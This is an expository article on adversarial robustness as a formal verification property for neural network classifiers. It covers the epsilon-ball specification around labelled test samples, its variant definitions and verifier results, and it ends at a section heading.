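# Adversarial robustness as a formal specification: a fixed attack radius around human-labelled test samples

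## Why robustness is specified around labelled examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or files, into classes. It is adversarially robust at an input if no small change to that input, even one chosen to cause an error, alters the class it returns. To prove that a neural network is robust, researchers need an exact mathematical definition of robustness. They usually define it around test inputs that a human has already labelled, because nobody knows how to write a general rule for the correct output for an image.

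### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that assigns a list of numbers to one of a finite set of classes. In MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers, commonly scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class (ten scores for digits) and outputs the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough. For instance, a malware detector can report a file as legitimate when the score is below zero and as malicious otherwise. Engineers don't write the rules that turn pixels into scores; a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match human labels on a large set of examples.

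A network that does well on such examples can still fail on inputs very close to them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that a network classifies correctly. A second picture can look the same to a person but get an incorrect label from the network. This second picture is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that harmful changes take little computation to find, but random changes are rarely harmful unless they are large.

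A norm, written ‖·‖, makes "very close" precise by measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all inputs whose distance from it is at most ε. With the L∞ norm and ε = 0.1, the ball around an MNIST digit contains every image made by changing each of the 784 pixels by at most a tenth of the pixel scale.

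### What a specification of "cat" would have to contain

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) defines a formal specification as a mathematically rigorous description of desired behaviour that an algorithm can check. Formal verification takes a specification, a model of the system and a model of its environment, and ideally produces a proof or a counterexample. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) applies this scheme to adversarial examples by treating the network as the system and the person who alters its inputs as the environment.

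Specifications of ordinary programs often have two parts, a condition on the input and a condition the output must then meet. For example, given any list of numbers, a sorting program must output the same numbers in ascending order. This specification is short and leaves open how the program sorts. It is useful as a check because describing the result is much easier than producing it.

Some neural networks allow the same treatment. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and engineers have built a version from neural networks that take five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and return one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) cites one of the requirements that the system's engineers wrote by hand, which is that the network must not advise "clear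 of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Engineers can write this requirement as a formula because each input is a meaningful quantity, and "directly ahead" corresponds to a range of angles.

The corresponding sentence for an image classifier would be "whenever x shows a cat, f(x) = cat". Formalising "x shows a cat" requires a formula over thousands of pixel values that is true of pictures of cats, in any pose and any light, and false of all other pictures. No one has such a formula. *CAMUS* (2019) makes the same point for self-driving cars. Any array of pixel values is technically an image, but only a few make sense, and nobody can describe which. To state that a car detected all pedestrians, one must first know whether and where the image contains pedestrians, and anyone who could extract this from the pixels without error would already have solved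 the task the network was built for. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue more generally that writing a proper specification over the inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the learning problem directly. Image classification therefore lacks the advantage that sorting had, where the correct result was easier to describe than to compute.

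*VERIFAI* (2019) accordingly calls formal specification of perception components "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The hedge is appropriate because the argument shows only that a complete specification of cat recognition would amount to a perfect cat recogniser, which leaves room for other kinds of requirements. Seshia and colleagues, for example, specify an entire automatic braking system by requiring that the vehicle's distance from surrounding objects stay above a minimum while it is moving. This requirement is precise, but it is about the car, not the perception network. They say that the image constraints derived from it guide the search for counterexamples but do not specify the network. *CAMUS* instead includes the simulator that generated the image in the formula, since the simulator's settings record where it placed each pedestrian, but a classifier of real photographs has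 no such record to draw on.

### Labelled examples as a substitute

A person cannot define "cat" in terms of pixels, but can look at a picture and say that it shows a cat. It is reasonable to assume that a change too small to notice leaves that label correct. The right answer is therefore known throughout a small ball in the input space around each labelled picture. Geng and colleagues use the term "data as specification" for the approach in which these neighbourhoods of labelled reference inputs are the only statement of correct behaviour. They mean it critically, because such a specification does not define correct behaviour outside the neighbourhoods.

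Let x̂ be a test input and y the class that a human assigned to it. In words, the property is that every input within distance ε of x̂ must receive the label y from the classifier. In symbols:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = y

The formula avoids the need to define "cat" formally. Its condition on the input uses only subtraction and comparison, so a computer can evaluate it without recognising anything. "Cat" appears only as the constant y, a label that a human supplied beforehand.

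The quantifier ∀x ("for all x") in the formula extends the requirement to every point of the ball. The ball contains infinitely many points, so a finite number of tests cannot establish the property, although one failed test refutes it. The distance ‖x − x̂‖ depends on the chosen norm, and the attack radius ε sets how far from x̂ the requirement extends. A person assigns the label y, so requiring f(x) = y means that the classifier must agree with that person's judgement. Many authors instead require f(x) = f(x̂), which demands only that the output stay the same, even if it is wrong at x̂.

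Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network in operation receives only a small part of all possible inputs, and that it makes little sense to require anything of it elsewhere. Usually nobody can define that part mathematically, so the common practice is to approximate it by small regions around the examples in a dataset. They also observe that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the requirement covers inputs that the dataset does not contain, so training on correct examples gives no assurance about the region around any of them.

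The substitute is also practically attractive for verification. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe obtaining a specification as a key challenge. They contrast properties that someone must develop by hand for each system with properties that are desirable for every network. Robustness is the second kind. The same formula can be applied to a digit classifier and an aircraft controller by changing only the reference inputs, the radius and the labels.

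### How the definition took shape, 2013 to 2017

The idea of a bounded change to the input came from computer security. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) studied an adversary who alters a malicious sample x⁰ until a detector accepts it as legitimate. The adversary looks for the input x with the lowest score g(x), where a low score means "legitimate", among inputs that satisfy d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. The distance d represents the effort the manipulation takes. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message stops making sense.

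They first attacked a linear classifier that told the digit 3 from the digit 7. The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, about 2.5 per cent of the maximum possible change of 199,920 (784 pixels × 255 levels). The altered 3s only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier reliably misclassified them. In a more realistic case, they attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain keywords occur. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so they allowed the adversary only to add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The changes did not have to be invisible. The altered file still deserved the label "malicious" because the attack had removed nothing from it.

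Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image recognition and introduced the name "adversarial examples". They reversed the search by looking for the smallest change r, measured in the L2 norm, that would make the network assign an image x to a chosen wrong class l, so that f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. On every network they studied, and for every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set, AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled every altered image "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. If this is a root-mean-square change per pixel, the measure they use for their digit experiments, it is less than two of 255 grey levels.

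Adversarial changes can reduce accuracy far more than much larger random noise. In one experiment, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hard for a person to read, yet the model's accuracy was still 51 per cent. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues presented their result as the failure of a common assumption that, for a small enough radius ε, a network will give a high probability to the correct class at any input within ε of a training example. People expected this because imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows. The formula above is very nearly the same assumption, stated as a requirement and applied to a test input instead of a training example.

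Both groups searched for failures, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist. Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues moved towards proof in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), they define a network as (x, δ)-robust if every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ receives the same label as x. They encoded this condition as a system of constraints for a solver, but kept the problem tractable by considering only a region around x where the network behaves linearly. They could therefore miss an adversarial example that was within δ of x but outside that region.

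Katz, Barrett and colleagues removed this restriction in *Reluplex* (2017) for networks of a few hundred units. They kept the definition, under the name "δ-local robustness", and built a solver that searches the entire ball for an input with a different label. Such an input is a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver establishes that none exists. They tested five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one of the ACAS Xu networks at five radii between 0.01 and 0.1. The solver proved robustness at every radius for three of the inputs. For the other two, it proved robustness at the smaller radii and found counterexamples at the larger ones.

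Although this definition is closely associated with images, its early proofs were on an aircraft controller. Engineers could also write requirements for that controller by hand, and the formula contained no human label. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verification began with such controllers and only later extended to properties that depend on a dataset. For image classifiers, the reference inputs then came from labelled data, and the label y became part of the specification.

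### The property that verification research still mostly studies

Verifiers have become far more capable, but they still mainly check local robustness. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) argues that the field "remains primarily centered on robustness properties" because, for inputs such as images or text, it is often impractical or impossible to state what the network should compute, while robustness is still well defined. Researchers have proposed other properties, including fairness constraints and robustness to meaningful transformations of an image, but local robustness remains the main focus. VNN-LIB, the standard language in which researchers pose problems to verifiers, was also designed around it.

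Specifications in newer languages can refer to the dataset explicitly. Cordeiro and colleagues give a robustness specification for MNIST in the language of CAISAR, a platform that passes specifications to several existing verifiers. The specification loads the network from one file and the labelled images from another, sets ε to 0.01, and requires that all valid inputs within that distance of each image receive the image's label. In VNN-LIB, which cannot refer to a dataset, the requirement for a single image takes a couple of thousand lines.

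## The logical form of the property

The property is an implication that must hold for every input x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = y. If x lies in the ball of radius ε around the labelled sample x̂, the classifier must give it the class y. The property therefore doesn't constrain inputs outside the ball, and it is refuted only by an input inside the ball that the classifier gives a different class.

### Inputs outside the ball, and counterexamples inside it

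An input outside the ball does not meet the condition, so the implication is vacuously true of it whatever class the classifier returns. Suppose two digit classifiers both return 7 throughout the ball of radius 0.1 around a handwritten 7. One classifies other digits well, while the other returns 7 for every image. Both satisfy the property at this sample. A classifier can also make an error at distance 0.11 from the sample without violating the property at radius 0.1.

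The negation of "every x in the ball gets class y" is "some x in the ball gets another class":

∃x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ∧ f(x) ≠ y

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ∧ means "and". Any x that makes this formula true is a counterexample to the implication. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an adversarial example this way, but compares f(x) with the classifier's own output at the sample. The property ignores how common errors are, so a ball containing a single error fails just as a ball full of errors does.

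Programs that check the property usually work with the negated formula. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard query language a precise meaning for the first time. A query is true of a network if some input satisfies all its assertions together. A robustness query therefore describes a violation, and the answer "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. Cordeiro and colleagues list this as a drawback of the language's first version, because whoever writes the query must first negate the intended property by hand. A query in the new version still tests whether an input exists, so a person or a higher-level tool must still negate the property.

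### One inequality for each rival class

The demand f(x) = y also has an internal structure. Write F_k(x) for the score that the network gives to class k. The classifier returns the class with the highest score, so f(x) = y means that F_y(x) > F_k(x) for every other class k. For a digit labelled 7, this makes nine inequalities, one for each rival digit. A single number, the margin, combines them:

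m(x) = F_y(x) − max F_k(x), with the maximum taken over all classes k other than y

The margin is positive exactly when all nine inequalities hold. The robustness property is then that the margin is positive at every point of the ball, or equivalently that the lowest margin in the ball is positive.

The property fails if at least one of the nine rivals scores at least as high as 7 somewhere in the ball, so an attacker who wants to change the 7 needs to find only one such rival. A verifier, a program that tries to prove the property, can consider the rivals separately. It checks whether the ball contains an image on which 0 scores at least as high as 7, then does the same for 1 and each remaining rival. The property holds if no such image exists for any of the nine.

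Definitions of robustness differ in how they treat ties. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a network robust at a sample if the true label scores higher than every other label for all allowed changes. They then say this is equivalent to there being no input on which the true label scores strictly less than some rival. The two conditions differ when the true label ties with a rival for the top score, which violates the first but not the second. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, requires a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as a failure. A classifier still has to return some class when there is a tie, commonly the first in its list, and neither inequality accounts for that rule.

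Roy and colleagues include both strict and non-strict comparisons in their language, so a query can use either. They leave the exact meaning of a comparison to the network's number format, because computers round their results. Two scores that differ slightly in exact arithmetic can therefore be equal in the running program.

### A worked example

Consider a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It returns class 1 if

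g(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1

is positive, and class 0 if it is negative. For a sample labelled 1, g acts as the margin. Let the sample be (0.5, 0.5) with label 1. Its margin is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, so the classifier gets it right.

Under the L∞ norm, each input can change by up to ε independently of the other, so the ball is a square. Both inputs raise g, and the margin is therefore lowest where both are as small as possible:

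(0.5 − ε) + 2(0.5 − ε) − 1 = 0.5 − 3ε

At ε = 0.1 the lowest margin is 0.2, which is positive, so every point of the square gets class 1 and the property holds. At ε = 0.2 the lowest margin is −0.1, so the property fails. The counterexample is the corner (0.3, 0.3), which anyone can check by substitution: 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.1. The classifier still returns class 1 on more than 98 per cent of this square, but the property requires class 1 at every point.

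The treatment of ties matters at exactly one radius. At ε = 1/6 the lowest margin is zero, at the corner (1/3, 1/3). The strict version of the property fails there, and the version that excludes only strictly lower scores holds. Both versions hold at any smaller radius and fail at any larger one. (Under another norm the ball has a different shape, and the property first fails at a different radius.)

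A ball can also contain points that are not possible inputs. Subtracting 0.1 from a black pixel, which has value 0, gives a value that no image file can hold. Tjeng and colleagues therefore add to the left side of the implication the condition that x must lie in the set of valid inputs. For images with m pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, this set is [0,1]ᵐ. Izza and Marques-Silva express the same idea more generally, with a predicate that is true of the inputs a system might receive. They observe that tools based on automated reasoning usually assume no such restriction, although pixel limits are a common exception.

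The extra condition makes the property easier to satisfy because it removes points that could have been counterexamples. For example, the same classifier can be tested on the sample (0.1, 0.9), also labelled 1, with ε = 0.35. Without the limits, the lowest margin is −0.15, at (−0.25, 0.55), so the property fails. With the limits, x₁ can fall only to 0, so the lowest margin is 0.1, at (0, 0.55), and the property holds. If no device can send the classifier a negative input, the counterexample at (−0.25, 0.55) is irrelevant.

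### Stability without correctness

The variant that requires f(x) = f(x̂), which Brau and colleagues and Izza and Marques-Silva both use, is the stability form:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x̂)

The label form replaces f(x̂) in the stability form with y. It is equivalent to the stability form together with the requirement that f(x̂) = y. The label form implies both conditions because it assigns y to every point in the ball, including x̂, which is at distance zero from itself. Conversely, if the output is constant throughout the ball and equals y at x̂, it equals y everywhere in the ball.

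The two forms can give different results when the classifier is wrong at the sample. Suppose the labeller had assigned (0.5, 0.5) to class 0. The classifier returns class 1 throughout the square of radius 0.1, so the stability form still holds there. But the label form fails at every radius, because the sample itself is a counterexample. A large margin in favour of the wrong class makes the stability form easier to satisfy. Brau and colleagues point out that a proof of stability for a confidently wrong model guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby.

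*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is stable against all attackers but has no predictive power. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this classifier would satisfy the stability form on every sample and the label form on a tenth of them. The paper calls the weaker property "stability" and reserves "robustness" for the label form.

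At ε = 0 the ball contains only x̂. The stability form then reduces to f(x̂) = f(x̂), which is true of any classifier, while the label form reduces to f(x̂) = y, which means that the sample is classified correctly. Robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the probability that a sample is both correctly classified and stable at radius ε, therefore equals ordinary accuracy when ε is zero.

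*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that papers often leave the definition of an adversarial example implicit, although several are in use. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody sort the definitions by what they compare with the classifier's output at the altered input x. Under "prediction change", an attack succeeds if that output differs from the output at the original input x̂. The stability form rules out these attacks. Under "corrupted instance", an attack succeeds if the output at x differs from the true class of x̂. The label form rules out these attacks. Under "error region", an attack succeeds if the output at x differs from the true class of x itself.

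These definitions coincide if the classifier is right at x̂ and the true class does not change within the ball. Otherwise they can disagree about a perfect classifier. For example, suppose inputs are pairs of bits, the true class is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the classifier computes exactly this rule. Changing (1, 1) to (1, 0) changes its output from 1 to 0. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, although 0 is the right answer for (1, 0). Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition in general because it alone guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. That definition is hard to apply in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* explains, altered inputs usually have no labels of their own. The label form instead uses the label of x̂ for the entire ball.

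### Four definitions and how they are related

Some definitions restrict the network's scores, rather than the returned class, on the right side of the implication. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions that arise, explicitly or implicitly, from different ways of training a network. All four have the same condition, ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, but differ in what they require of x. In the table below, F(x) is the network's full list of scores and F_y(x) is the score of the true class.

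| Definition | Demand for every x in the ball | Training method behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | the class with the highest score is y | adding altered copies of images to the training data |
| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | F_y(x) > η | adding a logical constraint to the training objective |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | training on the worst change found near each example |
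| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x̂‖ | limiting how fast the scores can change |

Classification robustness requires the true class to keep the highest score for every input within the attack radius. The strong version instead requires the true class's score to stay above a threshold, so that the property can be used in training. Training algorithms adjust a network by following the slope of a penalty, and "the class with the highest score" has no usable slope because it jumps from one class to another. The threshold gives a penalty that changes smoothly.

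Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities that sum to 1 and the threshold η is above 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability must score higher than any other. With a lower threshold the implication can fail. If η = 0.4 and the true class has probability 0.45, another class can have 0.5 and be predicted instead. The converse fails as well. With ten classes, for example, the true class can score highest with a probability of only 0.3 if the other nine share the rest evenly. Casadio and colleagues recommend a threshold above 0.5 and use 0.52 in their experiments.

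Lipschitz robustness LR(ε, L) implies standard robustness SR(ε, εL), because ‖x − x̂‖ is at most ε inside the ball and so L·‖x − x̂‖ is at most εL. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the scores to change by the full tolerance arbitrarily close to the sample. For example, a score that rises by 1 within a distance of 0.001 from the sample and then stays level satisfies SR(0.1, 1), but it violates LR(0.1, 10) because it changes at a rate of 1,000 near the sample.

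Casadio and colleagues argue that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz robust for any L, since the distance in the inequality can be arbitrarily small. This is true of functions in general but not of most ordinary networks. As Brau and colleagues point out, every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some L. That L may be too large to be useful.

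Standard and Lipschitz robustness do not imply classification robustness, nor does classification robustness imply either of them. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two images of a 7. The network gives the clear one an 85 per cent probability of being a 7. A change that reduces this to 83 per cent is harmless under all the definitions, and one that reduces it to 45 per cent and makes the network answer 9 is a failure under all of them. The other image is ambiguous, and the network gives it only 51 per cent. If a small change reduces this to 49 per cent, the answer flips to 9 although the scores have hardly moved. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, this change satisfies standard robustness but violates classification robustness. If a small change instead raises the probability to 91 per cent, the answer remains 7, so classification robustness holds, but the scores have moved too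 far for standard robustness.

They think classification robustness gives the wrong result in both cases for the ambiguous image. Whether they are right depends on how the output is used. If a machine sorts letters by the returned digit alone, a rise in confidence does no harm, but a changed digit sends the letter to the wrong place. Their argument is more persuasive for a system that passes the probabilities to another component.

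The definitions agree on clear images because the margin is large there. Suppose standard robustness holds, with the distance between score lists measured as the largest change in any one score. The true class's score can then fall by at most δ and a rival's score can rise by at most δ, so the margin can shrink by at most 2δ. If the network is right at x̂ with a margin above 2δ, classification robustness follows. With a smaller margin, standard robustness does not guarantee that the class stays the same.

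### What a verifier found for each definition

Casadio and colleagues tested how often networks satisfy these properties on two sets of greyscale images, each with ten classes. FASHION MNIST contains items of clothing at 28 × 28 pixels, and their version of GTSRB contains German traffic signs at 48 × 48 pixels. For each set they trained four small networks with 30 units in the hidden layer. One was a baseline trained only to classify correctly. The other three were each trained with an added penalty for violating one of SCR, SR or LR.

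All distances used the L∞ norm, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The networks limited each score to the range from −100 to 100 instead of converting the scores to probabilities, because the verifier, Marabou, could not handle the usual conversion function. Marabou checked three of the properties on 200 test images from each set. The figures are the percentages of images for which each property held.

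| Images | Property checked | Baseline | Trained with SCR | Trained with SR | Trained with LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASHION | CR | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| FASHION | SR | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| FASHION | LR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB | CR | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GTSRB | SR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| GTSRB | LR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The baseline networks almost never satisfied any of the properties. Inaccuracy does not explain this, since baseline networks of the same design with 100 hidden units classified 88.2 per cent of the clothing and 92.4 per cent of the signs correctly.

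No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image. Yet the networks trained for it satisfied standard robustness almost everywhere, far more often than the networks trained for standard robustness itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a network satisfy a weaker one. The constants also contribute to the contrast between the LR and SR rows, because they made SR much easier to satisfy. By the implication above, LR(0.1, 10) guarantees a tolerance of 0.1 × 10 = 1, whereas the standard property that Marabou checked allowed a tolerance of 10.

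The same tolerance helps to explain how a network can satisfy standard robustness on all the clothing images but classification robustness on only 34 per cent of them. With δ = 10, standard robustness guarantees that the class stays the same only if the margin is above 20, so an image with a smaller margin can satisfy standard robustness and still change class.

The evidence for strong classification robustness (SCR) is weaker. Casadio and colleagues say the table confirms that training with SCR improves classification robustness (CR), but CR rose only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent on clothing and from 0.5 to 1.0 per cent on signs, which is one image out of 200 in each case. SCR implies CR only if the scores are probabilities, and these networks had scores between −100 and 100. On that scale, a score of 0.52 for the true class may not be the highest. This may be one reason the training had so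 little effect.

### The network's own output or the human label

Training with constraints minimises a loss with two parts, weighted by α and β. The first penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises violations of the robustness constraint. Some researchers write the constraint with the true label, so that F(x) must stay close to y. Casadio and colleagues object that a network can then be perfectly stable around x̂ but still incur the robustness penalty because its answer there is wrong. Accuracy then affects both parts of the loss, so β no longer controls robustness alone. They therefore compare F(x) with the network's current output F(x̂). The same change does not work for strong classification robustness (SCR), because it would require finding the network's preferred class, an operation without a useful gradient that SCR was meant to avoid. This is one reason they advise against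 CR and SCR where possible.

Another reason is that a dataset may contain images near the border between two classes, where a small change should alter the answer. Requiring the class to stay fixed may then be inconsistent. Comparing classes with the network's own output rather than the human label avoids outright contradiction, but only because a classifier that always returns the same class satisfies every such requirement.

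This argument depends on a separate penalty for wrong answers. A verification result reported on its own includes no such penalty, so a constant classifier passes when predictions are compared with f(x̂). The label form excludes it. Diochnos and colleagues give a related reason for comparing with the true class of x̂, which is that one need not assume the classifier was right before the attack. If the true class stays the same throughout the ball, any violation of the label form is a misclassification, whereas a change of prediction may only correct an earlier error.

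When a classifier is in use, new inputs arrive without labels, so a program can establish at most that the classifier's output is stable. Brau and colleagues note that guaranteeing correctness at that stage would require the true answer, which no current method provides. It is therefore reasonable to use the network's own output as the reference during training and on new inputs, and the human label when scoring a classifier on a test set.

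### The property in a specification language

Vehicle lets a person write the label form almost as it appears in mathematics, and then translates it into queries for a verifier. The tutorial's example is a digit classifier. With shorter names, the core of its specification reads:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
score : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

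valid : Image -> Bool
valid x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

small : Image -> Bool
small d = forall i j . -epsilon <= d ! i ! j <= epsilon

wins : Image -> Label -> Bool
wins x y = forall k . k != y => score x ! y > score x ! k

robustAt : Image -> Label -> Bool
robustAt sample y = forall d .
  small d and valid (sample + d) => wins (sample + d) y
```

The exclamation mark selects an element, so x ! i ! j is the pixel in row i and column j. The definition of "valid" requires every pixel to be between 0 and 1. The definition of "small" applies the L∞ limit to each pixel of the change d. The definition of "wins" requires the label y to score strictly higher than every other label k, which gives the nine margin inequalities and counts a tie as a failure.

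The last definition is the robustness property. It ranges over changes d instead of altered images x, which is equivalent because x = x̂ + d. Its "forall d" covers infinitely many changes, while "forall k" covers only ten labels. The condition on the left of the arrow requires the change to stay within the attack radius and the altered pixels to stay valid. This is the label form because y comes from the dataset, not from the network.

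The specification then applies the property to each image and label in a dataset. It uses the keyword "foreach", so Vehicle reports a separate verdict for each image. With "forall", Vehicle would report only whether the property held for all the images. The user supplies the network, the images, the labels and the value of ε when running the program. In the tutorial's run, with ε = 0.005 and Marabou as the verifier, the property held for both images shown. The program completed nine queries for each image, which matches the number of rival digits.

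A specification can be easy to write even when the verifier cannot check it. Marabou works with linear arithmetic, so it can handle the L∞ limit but not necessarily a Euclidean one. It also accepts only one use of the network in each specification. This is enough for the label form, and for the stability form around a fixed sample, because one can compute f(x̂) beforehand and insert it as a constant. Properties that compare the outputs at two varying inputs need two copies of the network. In the new query language, Roy and colleagues let a writer declare a second network and state that it is equal to the first.

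Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, ran into these limits when they studied a network that steers a small glider. The network outputs a number instead of a class, so only standard and Lipschitz robustness apply. They put two copies of the network into one file to compare its outputs. They wanted to verify Lipschitz robustness but could not include the distance between the inputs in the formula, so they checked standard robustness with a tolerance of L/ε.

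This substitute is much weaker than the original. Its tolerance is L/ε, whereas Lipschitz robustness guarantees εL, which is far smaller when ε is small. With ε = 0.001 and L = 0.00001, the tolerance they checked was 0.01, a million times the Lipschitz tolerance of 0.00000001. Even so, the ordinary network satisfied the weaker property in the regions around only 17.0 per cent of the training points, and a network trained for robustness did so for 23.9 per cent. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that their version is less strict, and that a counterexample to it also refutes the Lipschitz property but a proof of it does not establish that property.

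## How the set of attacks grows with the radius

A larger attack radius allows every attack that a smaller one does, plus new ones, so a classifier that is robust at the larger radius is also robust at the smaller one. Each sample therefore has a single critical radius beyond which the classifier is no longer robust. That radius depends more on the norm and on how strongly the classifier's scores respond to the worst possible change than on how many inputs the ball contains.

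### Robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one

Let ε₁ and ε₂ be two radii with ε₁ ≤ ε₂, and let x be any input in the ball of radius ε₁ around x̂. Then ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε₁ ≤ ε₂, so x also lies in the ball of radius ε₂. The larger ball therefore contains the smaller one. If the classifier returns y everywhere in the larger ball, it also returns y everywhere in the smaller one. An adversarial example at ε₁ is also one at ε₂.

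This proof holds for any classifier and any norm. It also holds when inputs are restricted to valid pixel values, because the restriction removes the same impossible images from both balls. But it requires the right side of the implication to be the same at both radii. Standard robustness, for example, limits how far the scores may move. If the tolerance is set in proportion to the radius, at 1 for radius 0.1 and 0.5 for radius 0.05, a classifier can pass at the larger radius and fail at the smaller one. This happens if a score rises by 0.8 within 0.05 of the sample and then stays level.

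A program that searches for adversarial examples can fail at a large radius because of its settings, even if an adversarial example exists at a much smaller one. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found that with some standard step sizes PGD never reached the edge of the ball, so its effective radius was well below the stated one.

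### The critical radius

Take a sample that the classifier gets right and let the radius grow from zero. The property holds at ε = 0, and once it fails it can't hold again at a larger radius. There is therefore one threshold, the critical radius:

r(x̂) = inf { ‖x − x̂‖ : f(x) ≠ y }

The symbol "inf" stands for the greatest lower bound, which here is the distance to the nearest input that breaks the property. The property holds at every radius below r(x̂) and fails at every radius above it. Whether it holds at exactly r(x̂) depends on how the definition treats ties, as it did at 1/6 in the linear example. A misclassified sample has critical radius zero. If the classifier returns y for every valid input, no violation exists, so the critical radius is infinite.

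In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) call the critical radius the maximum safe radius and define it separately for each wrong class an attacker might target. For a digit labelled 7 there are nine such distances, and the critical radius is the smallest of them. They search only up to a chosen distance d, and if they find no adversarial example, they conclude that the safe radius is greater than d.

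Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the critical radius. Wu and colleagues show a traffic sign that a network reads correctly as "go right or straight", but reads as "go left or straight" after a change of Euclidean size 0.88. The critical radius of that image under L2 is therefore at most 0.88, and could be much smaller if a closer adversarial example exists. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it is a radius within which the output provably stays the same. Brau and colleagues point out that the largest certificate a sample can have is its distance to the decision boundary.

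Similar images with the same label have similar critical radii. If two such images are a distance t apart, any input that breaks the property at distance r from one is at most r + t from the other, by the triangle inequality. Their critical radii therefore differ by at most t.

Nesting also lets us find the critical radius by bisection. Suppose a verifier proves the property at 0.1 and finds a counterexample at 0.2. The critical radius lies between these values, so the next query is at 0.15, and each further query halves the interval. Brau and colleagues describe this as a way to produce certificates with any complete verifier.

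Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, run several of these queries at once, because a single query can take anything from seconds to the full time limit. Suppose the program is checking radii a and b, with a < b. A proof of robustness at b also holds at a, so the program stops the query at a. If it finds a counterexample at a, that counterexample also applies at b, so it stops the query at b. Running two queries in parallel cut the average search time per image from 9,781 seconds to 6,717, but used about a quarter more processor time because some of the work turned out to be unnecessary.

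### How much larger the ball becomes

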